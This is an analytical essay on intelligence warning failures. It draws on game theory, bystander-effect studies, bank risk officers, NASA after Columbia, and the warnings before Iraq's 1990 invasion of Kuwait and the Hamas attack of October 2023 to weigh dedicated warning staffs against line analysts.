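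If all ten were certain to warn, any of them could save c by keeping quiet. If all ten were certain to keep quiet, any of them would do better to warn. So if they all follow the same rule, the only stable one leaves it partly to chance, and each analyst stays silent with some probability q. Economists call this the symmetric equilibrium. An analyst who warns gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 of her colleagues stay silent too. She will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to her:

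b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

All n analysts stay silent with probability q^n, so

P(nobody warns) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The table gives the results when warning costs an analyst a fifth of what it is worth to her.

| Analysts who could warn | Chance that any one of them warns | Chance that nobody warns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
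| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding analysts makes it more likely that no one warns, although that probability never exceeds c/b. Each analyst's average gain is b − c, the same as if she always wrote the warning herself, so she gains nothing from having colleagues.

An officer who has sole responsibility warns whenever c is less than b, because he has nobody to leave it to. But he need not belong to a separate staff. The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always warns and the others never do, and an agency can choose that person by naming someone to the job. The woman who has followed one country for eight years already nearly has that role for events inside it. The wagons are harder to assign because ten desks each have some responsibility for them. Treverton's complaint is therefore strongest for threats that several desks share, and quite weak where each country has its own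 expert.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, every analyst has already noticed the wagons. Suppose instead that each of the ten has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing them. Those who notice have less reason to rely on their colleagues, so they warn about 55 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, and the chance that nobody warns stays at 17 percent. A single officer with the same chance of noticing would miss the wagons 70 percent of the time, however responsible he felt. To do better than the ten, he would have to notice more than 83 percent of such signs. This is a good reason to keep many people watching, even if some of them leave the writing of warnings to others.

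Analysts can also talk to each other. Diekmann found that only free communication gives a definite answer to what a rational player should do, and in an office one telephone call may be enough to settle who will write the warning. But if each analyst assumes that someone else is already writing it, they may never make the call.

Real analysts also differ from one another. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argue that groups whose members differ can overcome the problem. The railway specialist can write about wagons in an hour, whereas the trade analyst would need a day, so both can guess who ought to do it.

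Having analysts sign warnings jointly helps less than one might expect. Weesie and Franzen worked out that when volunteers share the burden, each person becomes more likely to volunteer, but larger groups still provide too little. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that the chance of nobody acting rises with group size even if only one volunteer has to do the work.

In the laboratory, people follow the theory only in part. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, with groups of 3 to about 100, people volunteered more often than predicted in most versions of the game. Small departures from the predicted rate matter a great deal in a big group. If each of 100 analysts warned 5 percent of the time instead of 1.6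 percent, the chance that nobody warned would drop from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. The 20 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for any actual agency, though the finding that individuals hold back more in larger groups is more reliable.

The assumption that c is less than b may be the shakiest. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, points out that a policymaker who acts on a false warning faces visible consequences, while the consequences of ignoring a true one are spread across predecessors, peers and the whole institution. Analysts are in much the same position, because a false alarm is blamed on the analyst who raised it and a miss on the agency. If an analyst personally loses more by warning than she gains, she will stay silent even when warning is her job alone. The former officer wants someone, by title, to have the duty of turning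 warnings into preventive action, and wants the institution to measure that person on it. Similarly, giving a warning officer the job will not do much unless a superior asks about missed threats as well as false alarms.

### How people behave in an emergency

Psychologists have studied the same reluctance in emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each of 72 New York University students alone in a room to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker, who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and ask for help. The student could not hear what any other listener was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room for help.

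| Other listeners, besides the victim | Students | Reported before the voice cut off | Average time (seconds) | Chance that at least one listener would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 | 85% |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 | 86% |
| 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 | 84% |

The last column comes from a formula in the article. If each of n listeners independently reports with probability P, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With five listeners at 31 percent each, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84 percent. Each student was far less likely to report when others seemed to be listening, but there would have been more students who could report, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

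The larger group was also slower to respond. By 45 seconds, a victim with one listener would have had about an even chance of getting help, while a victim with five would have had none. A similar delay in warning is dangerous the night before an invasion, but could be tolerable three months before, provided somebody eventually speaks up.

The students who failed to report were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided, afraid both of doing nothing and of making fools of themselves by overreacting. Analysts facing a threat they consider 10 percent likely could easily remain in that state for weeks. The students who thought others were listening also said this hadn't affected them, but as a group they plainly had been affected. So an agency can't rely on its line analysts to tell it whether having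 a warning staff makes them less careful.

Two of the three groups had only 13 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but later research supports the general effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 independent results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average (g = −0.35). If half of all people help when they are alone, an effect of that size would lower that share to roughly 36 percent. With two bystanders who each help at that rate and act independently, the victim would still have a 59 percent chance of getting help.

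The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when an attacker was present and when the bystanders were not strangers. Danger made a large difference in an earlier experiment by Fischer and others, which the British Psychological Society summarized. When a skinny man started getting violent, 50 percent of people who were alone went to help a woman, but only 6 percent of those with company did. When the man was a large brute, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

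The effect should be weaker among analysts in one agency than among strangers, because the analysts usually know one another. It should also be weaker for obvious threats, such as a fifth division at the border, which every branch will mention. But much of the early evidence for a strategic warning, such as missing freight wagons in April, is ambiguous and not yet alarming, so analysts are likely to leave it for one another to mention.

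### Leaving it to the warning staff

The same game can show when a country analyst would leave warning to a specialist staff. Suppose she has noticed the wagons and believes that the staff will notice them and warn with probability w. Silence is then worth b × w to her, and warning is worth b − c. She will stay silent if

w > 1 − c/b,

which is 80 percent when c/b is 0.2.

If she thinks the staff catches half of such threats, she will keep warning, and the staff will usefully catch some of the threats she misses. If she thinks it catches 90 percent, she will stop. If she is right, the leader will hear about 90 percent of the threats she notices instead of all of them. If the staff catches only half, he will hear about half. So a staff does the most damage when its reputation is much better than its performance. The agencies' reliance on the national warning officer, which the DCI Task Force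 criticized, may have been an example.

In one version of the seizure experiment, some students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in a hospital emergency ward. If people leave things to specialists, these students should have waited for him. All of them reported the seizure, about as quickly as students who thought the other listener was an ordinary classmate. However, this group had only five students, and none could assume that the specialist had been assigned to help.

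The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued more broadly that extra protection can backfire. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001. He gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security. The first was common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. The second was social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others. The third was overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks.

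Shirking has to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a second, independent office. Suppose one office misses 30 percent of threats. Adding an equally good one cuts the joint miss rate to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If both then relax and each misses 50 percent, the joint rate is 25 percent. Each would have to miss more than about 55 percent before the two together did worse than the first did alone. But if both offices miss the same threats, the joint rate stays at 30 percent even if neither relaxes. Overcompensation is the leader's mistake. He might leave his citizens in the neighbouring country for an extra fortnight because two offices are now watching the border.

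Sagan's argument has some support, mostly indirect. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it acquired more guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but measuring their size requires data on real guards. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, suggests that guards might also stop feeling like valued members of a team, and mentions interviews suggesting that this and related effects had occurred at some American nuclear plants. But he correctly adds that none of this rules out a substantial benefit from more guards, and that Sagan acknowledges this.

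Agencies can use Sagan's argument to tell useful redundancy from wasteful duplication. Two offices that summarize the same cables for the same readers are duplicates, and closing one would save salaries and lose very little. If one office reads the army's messages and the other counts railway wagons, the second can catch what the first misses. They should write their judgments separately before comparing them, so that neither can wait for the other. A named element in each agency, like the focal points in Gates's design, would help with this. An agency could check for duplication by counting the real threats that only one of the two offices reported. If there are hardly any after several years, the second office is probably a duplicate.

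### Risk officers in banks

Banks have faced a similar choice. Every trader and loan officer ought to consider what could go wrong, but their bonuses depend on profits, and a trader can make steady money for years from a bet that will one day lose a fortune. From the 1990s onwards, more and more banks appointed a chief risk officer to oversee risk across the firm. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at once.

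Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. Four of the score's six parts covered the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether he was an executive, whether he was among its five best-paid people, and how his pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than most.

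They measured a bank's tail risk as the average fall in its shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11 percent lower tail risk during the crisis. They also had fewer bad loans and better profits. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher went with 5 to 13 percent lower tail risk in the following year, depending on the method. On an average bad day, shares would fall roughly 4.1 to 4.4 percent instead of 4.7.

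These are modest but useful reductions, if the risk officers caused them. Cautious banks might both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk controls in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The link between stronger controls and lower risk remained when each bank was compared with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in caution. But a bank could become more cautious one year and change both together. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that this could not explain the whole link, though they acknowledged that the effects of caution and of risk controls were very hard to separate. Banks with stronger controls also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference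 was no longer significant after a better adjustment for size.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied whether a bank's performance in the crisis was related to whom its risk officer reported to. They collected data on 372 American banks for 2006 and compared their share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to the end of 2008. All the banks in the sample had a risk officer by 2008, up from 40 percent in 1994, so having one can't explain why some did better. Banks did significantly better than the others if their risk officer reported directly to the board, and significantly worse if the officer reported to the chief executive.

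Most of the study's other measures of risk governance made no significant difference, and a researcher who tests many measures will sometimes find one that seems to work by chance. The banks also chose their own reporting lines, so other differences between them may explain the result. Still, the result makes sense, because a chief executive who wants growth has little reason to listen to a subordinate who argues against it.

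Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that many banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives soared after the banks appointed risk officers. They suggest that the officers favoured these derivatives because they wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, and that the appointment itself made other managers feel entitled to take chances. The American Sociological Association, which publicized the study, described this as encouraging managers to let down their guard, which is much the same complaint that is made about warning staffs.

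The three studies can all be right, because Pernell and her colleagues studied what happened after banks appointed risk officers, whereas the other two compared officers with more and less power or independence. A bank that appoints a weak officer may become more careless without being better protected. The equivalent in intelligence would be that line analysts stop looking for warning signs while the chief of the warning staff answers to the same managers who defend the analytic line.

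The comparison has limits. A powerful risk officer can stop a trade and learns fairly soon whether a loan has gone bad, while a warning officer can't stop anything and may wait decades for an invasion. We can also learn little from the banks with weak risk officers about how well the shared duty could work, since nothing suggests that those banks trained and rewarded their traders for thinking about rare losses.

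### NASA after Columbia

NASA had a safety office when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers and managers had discussed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the investigators found that the safety organization had been silent, though they had expected to find it deeply involved at every level of shuttle management. So formal responsibility was not enough to make the specialists speak up.

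The board concluded that NASA's safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. It wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and requirements and any waivers of them. It also wanted an independent safety organization with authority over all levels of safety oversight. Under such a system, managers who were behind schedule could not waive a safety requirement on their own.

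NASA created a technical authority but changed how it worked after one year, under a new administrator. NASA (2004) also described a new Engineering and Safety Center, which brought in experts from around the country to test, analyse and review problems independently. The center is more like a warning staff than the technical authority is, because it could investigate problems that a programme's own engineers had stopped worrying about.

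Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. In a statement on SpaceRef, several members of the group that checked NASA's preparations for flying again warned that ticking off the board's recommendations one at a time could make NASA seem to have accomplished more than it had. They described "persistent cultural symptoms" they had seen throughout their work. A commentator in SpaceNews thought the technical authority was modeled too closely on the nuclear Navy, whose safety record the board's chairman, an admiral, hoped NASA could approach. The commentator believed NASA could not reorganize itself around safety to that extent without giving up much of what made it good at exploring space, and that it needed some remedies designed for it.

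The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and every crew came home. This is limited evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 67 percent even if nothing had improved. NASA also redesigned equipment and inspected the shuttles in orbit, so the technical authority was responsible for at most part of any improvement.

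The authority the board wanted was also much stronger than anything a warning staff can expect. It could refuse a waiver, and managers would then have to fix the problem before launching. A warning officer who is sure about the wagons can only tell the leader and hope he listens.

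## Are separate warners heard?

Whether a leader listens to a warning may depend on who gives it. Defenders of line analysts would send an expert he already knows, while supporters of a separate staff would send a senior person who has no earlier judgment to defend. Before the attacks on Kuwait in 1990 and Israel in 2023, people outside the ordinary reporting line gave warnings. Information that has since become public shows who received them and why they had so little effect.

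### Kuwait, July 1990

On 17 July 1990 Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq, publicly accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of robbing Iraq by pumping more oil than their quotas allowed. He was short of money after his long war with Iran. His best troops, the Republican Guard, began to mass near the Kuwaiti border. Al-Monitor (2015) puts the force at more than 100,000 by 25 July. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August and seized the whole country.

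Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, had concluded about a week earlier that Iraq would invade. According to histories of the crisis, he issued a "warning of war" on 25 July that put the chance of some Iraqi military operation at better than 60 percent. He issued a "warning of attack" shortly before the invasion.

Allen later explained his reasoning to Mitzel (1997), an Air Force officer who reported it in the Air War College study *When Will We Listen?*. Allen relied mainly on images that showed Iraqi preparations and the positions and numbers of the troops. He thought the force was much larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's share of the Rumaylah oil field, which lies across the border. Saddam's speeches were not central to his analysis. Mitzel thinks they should have been, and that they made an invasion nearly certain as early as 17 July. But Mitzel picked out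 the speeches after the invasion, and he admits that in the early months of 1990 Saddam had aimed his threats at Israel and the United States.

Line analysts' views were closer to Allen's than one might expect. In the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990*, they wrote that Iraq "probably is not bluffing". They expected any first attack to be a limited operation to put pressure on Kuwait, because they thought Saddam almost certainly feared that a broader one would bring in the United States. They also noted that his force would soon be able to carry out any operation he chose.

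Allen and the line analysts both warned of trouble on the same day. They disagreed mainly about how much of Kuwait Saddam would take, but Allen's 60 percent estimate covered everything from a border raid to a conquest, so it didn't reflect that disagreement. A leader who read both documents could reasonably have prepared for the loss of an oil field. He would have learned more from two figures, such as 40 percent for a limited attack and 20 percent for a full invasion.

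The line analysts' concern then seems to have faded, at least in print. The main article on Iraq in the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Monday, 30 July 1990* treats the crisis as an attempt to extort money and predicts more intimidation. But the first two pages of that issue are blank in the released copy and may have held something more alarming.

The Defense Intelligence Agency sent two quite different messages at the same time. Patrick Lang, its Defense Intelligence Officer for the Middle East, wrote directly to the agency's director, while the regular reports went to their usual readers. The table is based on Brian Shellum's 1997 chronology for the agency.

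| Date | Lang | The agency's regular reports |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | The build-up is "not a rehearsal" | Iraq is unlikely to use significant force, though small incursions are possible |
| 25–27 July | With analysts from the Middle East division, tells Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq will invade | Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days but is unlikely to use force; tensions are subsiding |
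| 30–31 July | Saddam isn't bluffing and has enough troops to take Kuwait and eastern Saudi Arabia | Some military action is likely if Kuwait stands firm |
| 1 August | | An invasion is imminent |

Lang was about twelve days ahead of his own agency's reports. He was a regional expert, and warning was only part of his job, so his record supports those who think that knowing a country helps an analyst see a threat. It also supports those who want someone to be able to write to senior officials without the agreement of the people who produce the daily reports. Some line analysts evidently shared his view by 27 July, since they went with him to see the ambassador. On the same day, the agency's digest reported that tensions were subsiding.

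Lang's first message reached General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a later one, three days before the invasion, Lang argued that Saddam had moved more troops than he would need for a bluff and so meant to use them. According to Bob Woodward's *The Commanders* (1991), Powell regarded this as only a personal assessment with no new hard information. He noted that the Iraqis still lacked enough communications and munitions, and had no aircraft in place to support a ground attack.

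Powell had sensible reasons for doubt. The absence of aircraft is evidence against an invasion, as the absence of a reserve call-up was in the border example. But an attacker can move aircraft in the last few hours, so a leader who waits for them will have almost no time to act. The agency confirmed only on 1 August that Iraqi artillery had moved to its forward positions.

Powell's remark also shows a disadvantage of letting a warner bypass coordination. Lang's message was undiluted, but because nobody else had signed it, Powell could treat it as one man's opinion. If ten regional analysts had agreed with the estimate, he would have had to explain why all ten were wrong to dismiss it. A separate warner could get some of this support without giving anyone a veto by listing the analysts who had read the evidence and agreed.

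### Why officials preferred other advice

James Baker, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that nobody believed Saddam would attack, because no realistic calculation of his interests could have predicted a full invasion. The same argument misled analysts about Egypt in 1973. Mitzel quotes Baker's recollection that King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt were still reassuring the Americans on 31 July that Saddam was only blustering. Israel's intelligence service had advised that his rhetoric was meant to deter an Israeli attack. Most American allies privately worried that the United States might overreact.

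Allen told Mitzel that he could not get the president's national security team to stop relying on the Arab leaders' personal assessments. This is Allen's own account, but Baker's memoirs are consistent with it. The president was comparing an official's memorandum with the word of heads of state who knew Saddam and lived next to him. Their advice seemed expert, but it also suited their wish to settle the quarrel without American interference.

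They also shared a belief that one Arab state would not attack another. A counterexample came in 1961, when Britain sent troops to Kuwait because it feared an Iraqi invasion. Mitzel considers that a correct warning, but it is hard to be sure, because no invasion came and the troops may have deterred one.

An Air Force chronology on GulfLINK (1996) records that American intelligence warned the administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade. The administration seems to have judged an invasion too unlikely to prepare for, when it should also have weighed the drawbacks of preparing. According to The National Interest's *When Deterrence Failed*, Baker later agreed that stronger American words could have stopped the invasion. If so, a public threat might have been worth making even if the probability of an invasion was far below 60 percent. It could have angered the Arab leaders who were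 trying to mediate, but that would have mattered much less than preventing a war.

A few days later the president got a similar warning and acted on it. A speaker at Brookings (2015) recalled that on 5 August President Bush asked when the Iraqis would be ready to invade Saudi Arabia, and William Webster, the Director of Central Intelligence, answered, "Now, Mr. President." The decision to send American forces to the Gulf followed. Webster's evidence was again a build-up of troops on a border, and nobody knew whether Saddam intended to go further. But Saddam had just invaded Kuwait, which the doubters had thought he would not do, and this time Webster was answering the president's own question.

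Iraq did not go on to conquer Saudi Arabia. Either the American troops deterred Saddam or he had never planned to do it, in which case Webster's answer helped bring about a very expensive precaution against a threat that didn't exist. Few people held that against Webster, because Saddam had already taken Kuwait, but an officer who gives the same kind of warning before the first invasion doesn't have that protection.

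### Israel before October 2023

Israel already had a unit meant to prevent this kind of error. After the surprise attack of October 1973, its military intelligence directorate created a small office to argue against prevailing judgments. It is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems likely." The office had about as much access as supporters of a separate warning staff could want. Yosef Kuperwasser, who once ran the directorate's research division, wrote in 2007 that its officers were experienced, analysts respected them, and their papers went straight to the director and the main decision-makers.

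On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of fighters into Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Most Israeli officials had believed that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet and that Israeli military strength deterred it from a major attack.

The head of the devil's advocate unit had argued against that belief four times in the weeks before. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes him as having written notes on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case at an annual strategic review on the 26th and at a weekly discussion before the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He thought Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He wrote that the notes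 went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government.

He gave this account in a letter nearly two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress how clearly he had warned. The letter shows that he sent the notes widely, but not how many recipients read them. He gave reasons why Hamas might want a fight soon, but a reader could have taken "confrontation" to mean another exchange of rockets. Allen's wording, a military operation "of some sort", also left room for something much smaller than what happened.

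A noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had far more specific evidence. Lawfare describes three warnings she wrote over six months about Hamas exercises in which fighters practised raids on civilian and military targets. In July 2023 she warned her commanders that Hamas intended a massacre in the communities near Gaza. One senior officer called the scenario imaginary. Shortly before the attack she emailed another warning that Hamas had practised its plan heavily and already had forces that could carry it out. According to The Jerusalem Post, the recipients included the intelligence officer of the division that guarded the Gaza border.

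Women soldiers who watched the border fence on surveillance screens saw some of the same preparations. They reported men digging holes, placing explosives and practising on a mock fence. Border guards sent a classified warning to the top intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command weeks before the attack, according to The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses*.

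The devil's advocate could reach the head of military intelligence, but in his own summary he argued from regional politics. The noncommissioned officer had watched Hamas rehearse, but she had to rely on officers who didn't believe her. If he had brought her evidence to the meeting on 27 September, he could have described a particular attack that Hamas was practising, and the others would have had to explain the exercises as well as disagree with him about Saudi Arabia. They might have explained the exercises away, but the warning would have been more serious.

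This is an argument for a mixed arrangement, in which a small staff that already has the leader's attention looks for worried line analysts and takes their evidence to him under its own name. The staff would have to seek them out, because a junior officer whose superiors have dismissed her warnings three times may not know the staff exists or may be afraid to go over their heads.

### What the inquiries found

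One of the main inquiries the Israeli army published in February 2025 examined the night before the Hamas attack. According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, investigators listed at least five signs that reached military intelligence and Southern Command, including dozens of Israeli SIM cards that Hamas had activated in Gaza and suspicious movements of its rocket units. Officers found a plausible explanation for each one, mostly that similar things had happened before without an attack.

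They may have been right to dismiss each sign on its own. Suppose the chance of a major attack on any given night is 1 in 1,000, and each of the five signs is twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign then raises the chance to only 0.2 percent. If the signs are independent, all five together multiply the odds by

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32,

which raises the chance to about 3 percent. An officer who explains away each sign before considering the next will never notice this. Most commanders would move troops overnight for a 3 percent chance of a massacre.

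Southern Command had a model for adding such signs together. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes an officer, identified only as A., who was on paternity leave near the Gaza border and followed events over a secure telephone line. When he heard about the SIM cards, he immediately consulted the model. The army still did not raise the alarm along the border. A list of indicators helps only if someone has considered how many matches are enough and a commander is willing to act on it before he is certain.

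An inquiry into the intelligence directorate found that officers were so sure Israel had deterred Hamas that they dismissed contrary information or reinterpreted it to fit, The Jerusalem Post reports. Sources in the directorate said that every military, security and political level shared in the main failure. They have an interest in spreading the blame, but the devil's advocate's list of recipients gives their claim some support.

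The army had also had a copy of the Hamas attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". At a General Staff meeting in July 2022, according to Ynet, the head of the operations division ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nobody carried them out. When the attack came, the army's chief knew nothing about the plan, according to another report in Ynet's *IDF Military Intelligence* coverage. The warning had succeeded at first, since a senior officer believed the plan and gave an order. A warning staff could have helped by asking every few months what had become of that order.

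In November 2025 a panel of reserve officers led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and judged many of them inadequate. It listed the failure to give warning, despite good information, among the main causes of the disaster. Whether the directorate has become more open to dissent since then is disputed. In Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*, dozens of the directorate's reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, complain that rigid thinking still stifles opposing views. They may have had their own quarrels with the directorate, but they were better placed than most outsiders to know.

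### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

The head of the Israeli unit says he believed his own warning, but his readers couldn't easily tell whether he meant it or was only doing his job. Betts had the same worry about devil's advocates, and psychologists have tested a similar idea.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which one member was assigned to play devil's advocate. Some of the groups with an advocate knew that he held the view he was arguing for, some knew that he held the opposite view, and some did not know what he thought. The sincere dissenter prompted people to come up with more and better solutions than the advocate did in any of these three cases.

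Surprisingly, the advocate who believed his own argument did no better. He held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter, and the group knew it, but giving him the role seems to have weakened his effect. Perhaps people feel less need to answer a colleague when they can attribute his objections to his job. In a companion experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more arguments for their original view. A leader might similarly come away from the official objections more confident than before.

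These experiments measured the thinking of volunteers in short discussions, and didn't test whether anyone detected a rare threat. They also compared two kinds of dissent, so they don't show that an assigned critic is worse than no critic. Earlier research suggests that an assigned critic is better than none. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) gave business students a case to solve and found that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together, so an agency might want to remove a devil's advocate even if it found him useful.

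American officials tried a different kind of organized dissent in 1976. George Bush, then the Director of Central Intelligence, let outside experts examine the evidence on Soviet strategic forces and write a competing assessment. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its members sincerely thought the agencies underestimated the Soviet Union, which was largely why officials had chosen them. Some of their criticisms were good, such as that analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But they also suggested that the lack of evidence of a new Soviet system for finding submarines might mean the Soviets had already deployed one. Sincere dissenters can get a hearing and still be wrong, particularly if they are all chosen for holding the same opinion.

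A devil's advocate could help his sincere warnings stand out by attaching his own probability to every paper, separately from the argument he has to make. If his duty is to attack the view that an invasion is unlikely, he might write the strongest case he can and add that he puts the chance at 3 percent. When he later writes 40 percent, his readers will know that he isn't simply doing his job. This would work only if he gave low figures most of the time and his superiors let him admit that he found many of his own papers unconvincing.

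### A good staff with a bad reputation

Even without a duty to disagree, a warning staff that does its job well may look unreliable. Suppose it watches 100 situations around the world, 2 of which become crises. It catches 90 percent of the crises, but it also warns in 20 percent of the situations that come to nothing. The line analysts catch only 50 percent of the crises and raise false alarms in 2 percent of the other situations. The share of the staff's warnings that are right is

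(2 × 0.90) / (2 × 0.90 + 98 × 0.20) = 1.8 / 21.4, or about 8 percent.

The table gives the same calculation for each way of combining the two, on the assumption that their errors are independent.

| Leader hears a warning when | Correct warnings | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Crises caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff warns | 1.8 | 19.6 | 8% | 90% |
| The line analysts warn | 1.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 50% |
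| Both warn | 0.9 | 0.4 | 70% | 45% |
| Either warns | 1.9 | 21.2 | 8% | 95% |

The staff catches nearly twice as many crises as the line analysts do, but a leader who judges both by how often their warnings come true will think the line analysts are about four times as good. He may form that opinion quickly, since few leaders will wait for a twentieth warning before judging the staff. The chance that the first five warnings will all be false is 64 percent for the staff and about 13 percent for the line analysts.

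Requiring both to agree before a warning goes to the leader solves the reputation problem. He would get only about one warning per 100 situations, and it would usually be right. But he would get no warning of more than half of the crises, including some that the staff had spotted. The agency's warnings would be more credible partly because it withheld the difficult ones.

Agreement between the staff and the line analysts is also weaker evidence if their errors are not independent. If the line analysts warn only after the staff has, a leader who requires both to warn gets exactly the line analysts' warnings, which are right 34 percent of the time. He might mistakenly treat the staff's agreement as a second, independent opinion.

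A leader can learn more by looking at who warned and who didn't. With independent errors, the chance of a crisis in each case is as follows:

| | Line analysts warn | Line analysts silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff warns** | 70% | 4.5% |
| **Staff silent** | 6% | 0.1% |

The 6 percent figure is surprising. A warning from the line analysts becomes much less alarming if the staff sees nothing wrong, because a staff that misses only one crisis in ten would probably have noticed a real one. So although a leader may learn to ignore the warnings of a staff that raises many false alarms, it can be very useful to know when that staff sees no threat. The leader would lose this benefit by closing the staff because of its false alarms, or by hearing only the warnings on which both groups agreed.

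When the staff warns alone, the chance of a crisis is 4.5 percent, slightly below the 5 percent at which it is worth spending 1 unit on precautions to avert a loss of 20. If the loss were 50 units, the threshold would be 2 percent and the leader should prepare. In either case, he could first order extra satellite coverage. If that cost 0.1 units and would settle the question in time, checking all the staff's lone warnings would cost about 2 units per 100 situations. The checks would reveal 0.9 crises that the line analysts had missed, saving about 17 units after the cost of precautions.

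This suggests that vetting would be better used to decide what to ask of the leader than whether a warning goes out. A warning from the staff alone might come with a request for more collection, while a joint warning might come with a plan to evacuate citizens or move troops. The staff would then demand expensive action from the leader less often, but nobody would suppress what it had noticed. Officials might still use a request for satellite coverage to put off a decision, so the request needs a date by which they will look at the results.

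### Rank, access, record and trust

Rank helps a warner reach the leader, but it doesn't guarantee that the leader will accept the warning. The Israeli noncommissioned officer plainly needed more rank. Allen had much more, and he still could not outweigh two heads of state. In 1992 the DCI Task Force called his post a "token approach" to national warning because the agencies had not given it enough support or clear powers. Customers who praised the warning officer's work also felt some disdain for the agencies, which seemed divided and indecisive about warning. A leader who sees the agencies this way can always find one of their reports to support his own view, as anyone could have done in the last week of July 1990.

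A direct channel to the leader is also worth having, but the devil's advocate's notes show that it guarantees little. The notes went to everybody, so nobody in particular had to reply. Gates's 1992 rules dealt with this inside the agencies by requiring written reactions by a deadline. A similar rule for policymakers would be more valuable but much harder to enforce. Perhaps the most a staff can expect is that one named official will record whether the leader accepted the warning, what he decided, and when he will look at it again.

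A good record takes years to build and will always be incomplete because, as Grabo pointed out, successful warnings may go unnoticed even within the government. In the meantime, a staff can protect its reputation by stating probabilities. Suppose the staff in the example above tells the leader that its ordinary warnings each have about an 8 percent chance of coming true. If the first five are false, it has not broken any promise, as it would have if it had said only "we warn".

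The leader's relationship with the warner may matter most, and it is the hardest thing to create through reorganization. Bush already trusted Mubarak and King Hussein when the crisis began, and Allen could not build that kind of trust with a memorandum. A leader will seldom welcome a warner who appears only when something terrible may happen. A warning staff might do better to give its evidence to the people who brief the leader every day and let them deliver it.

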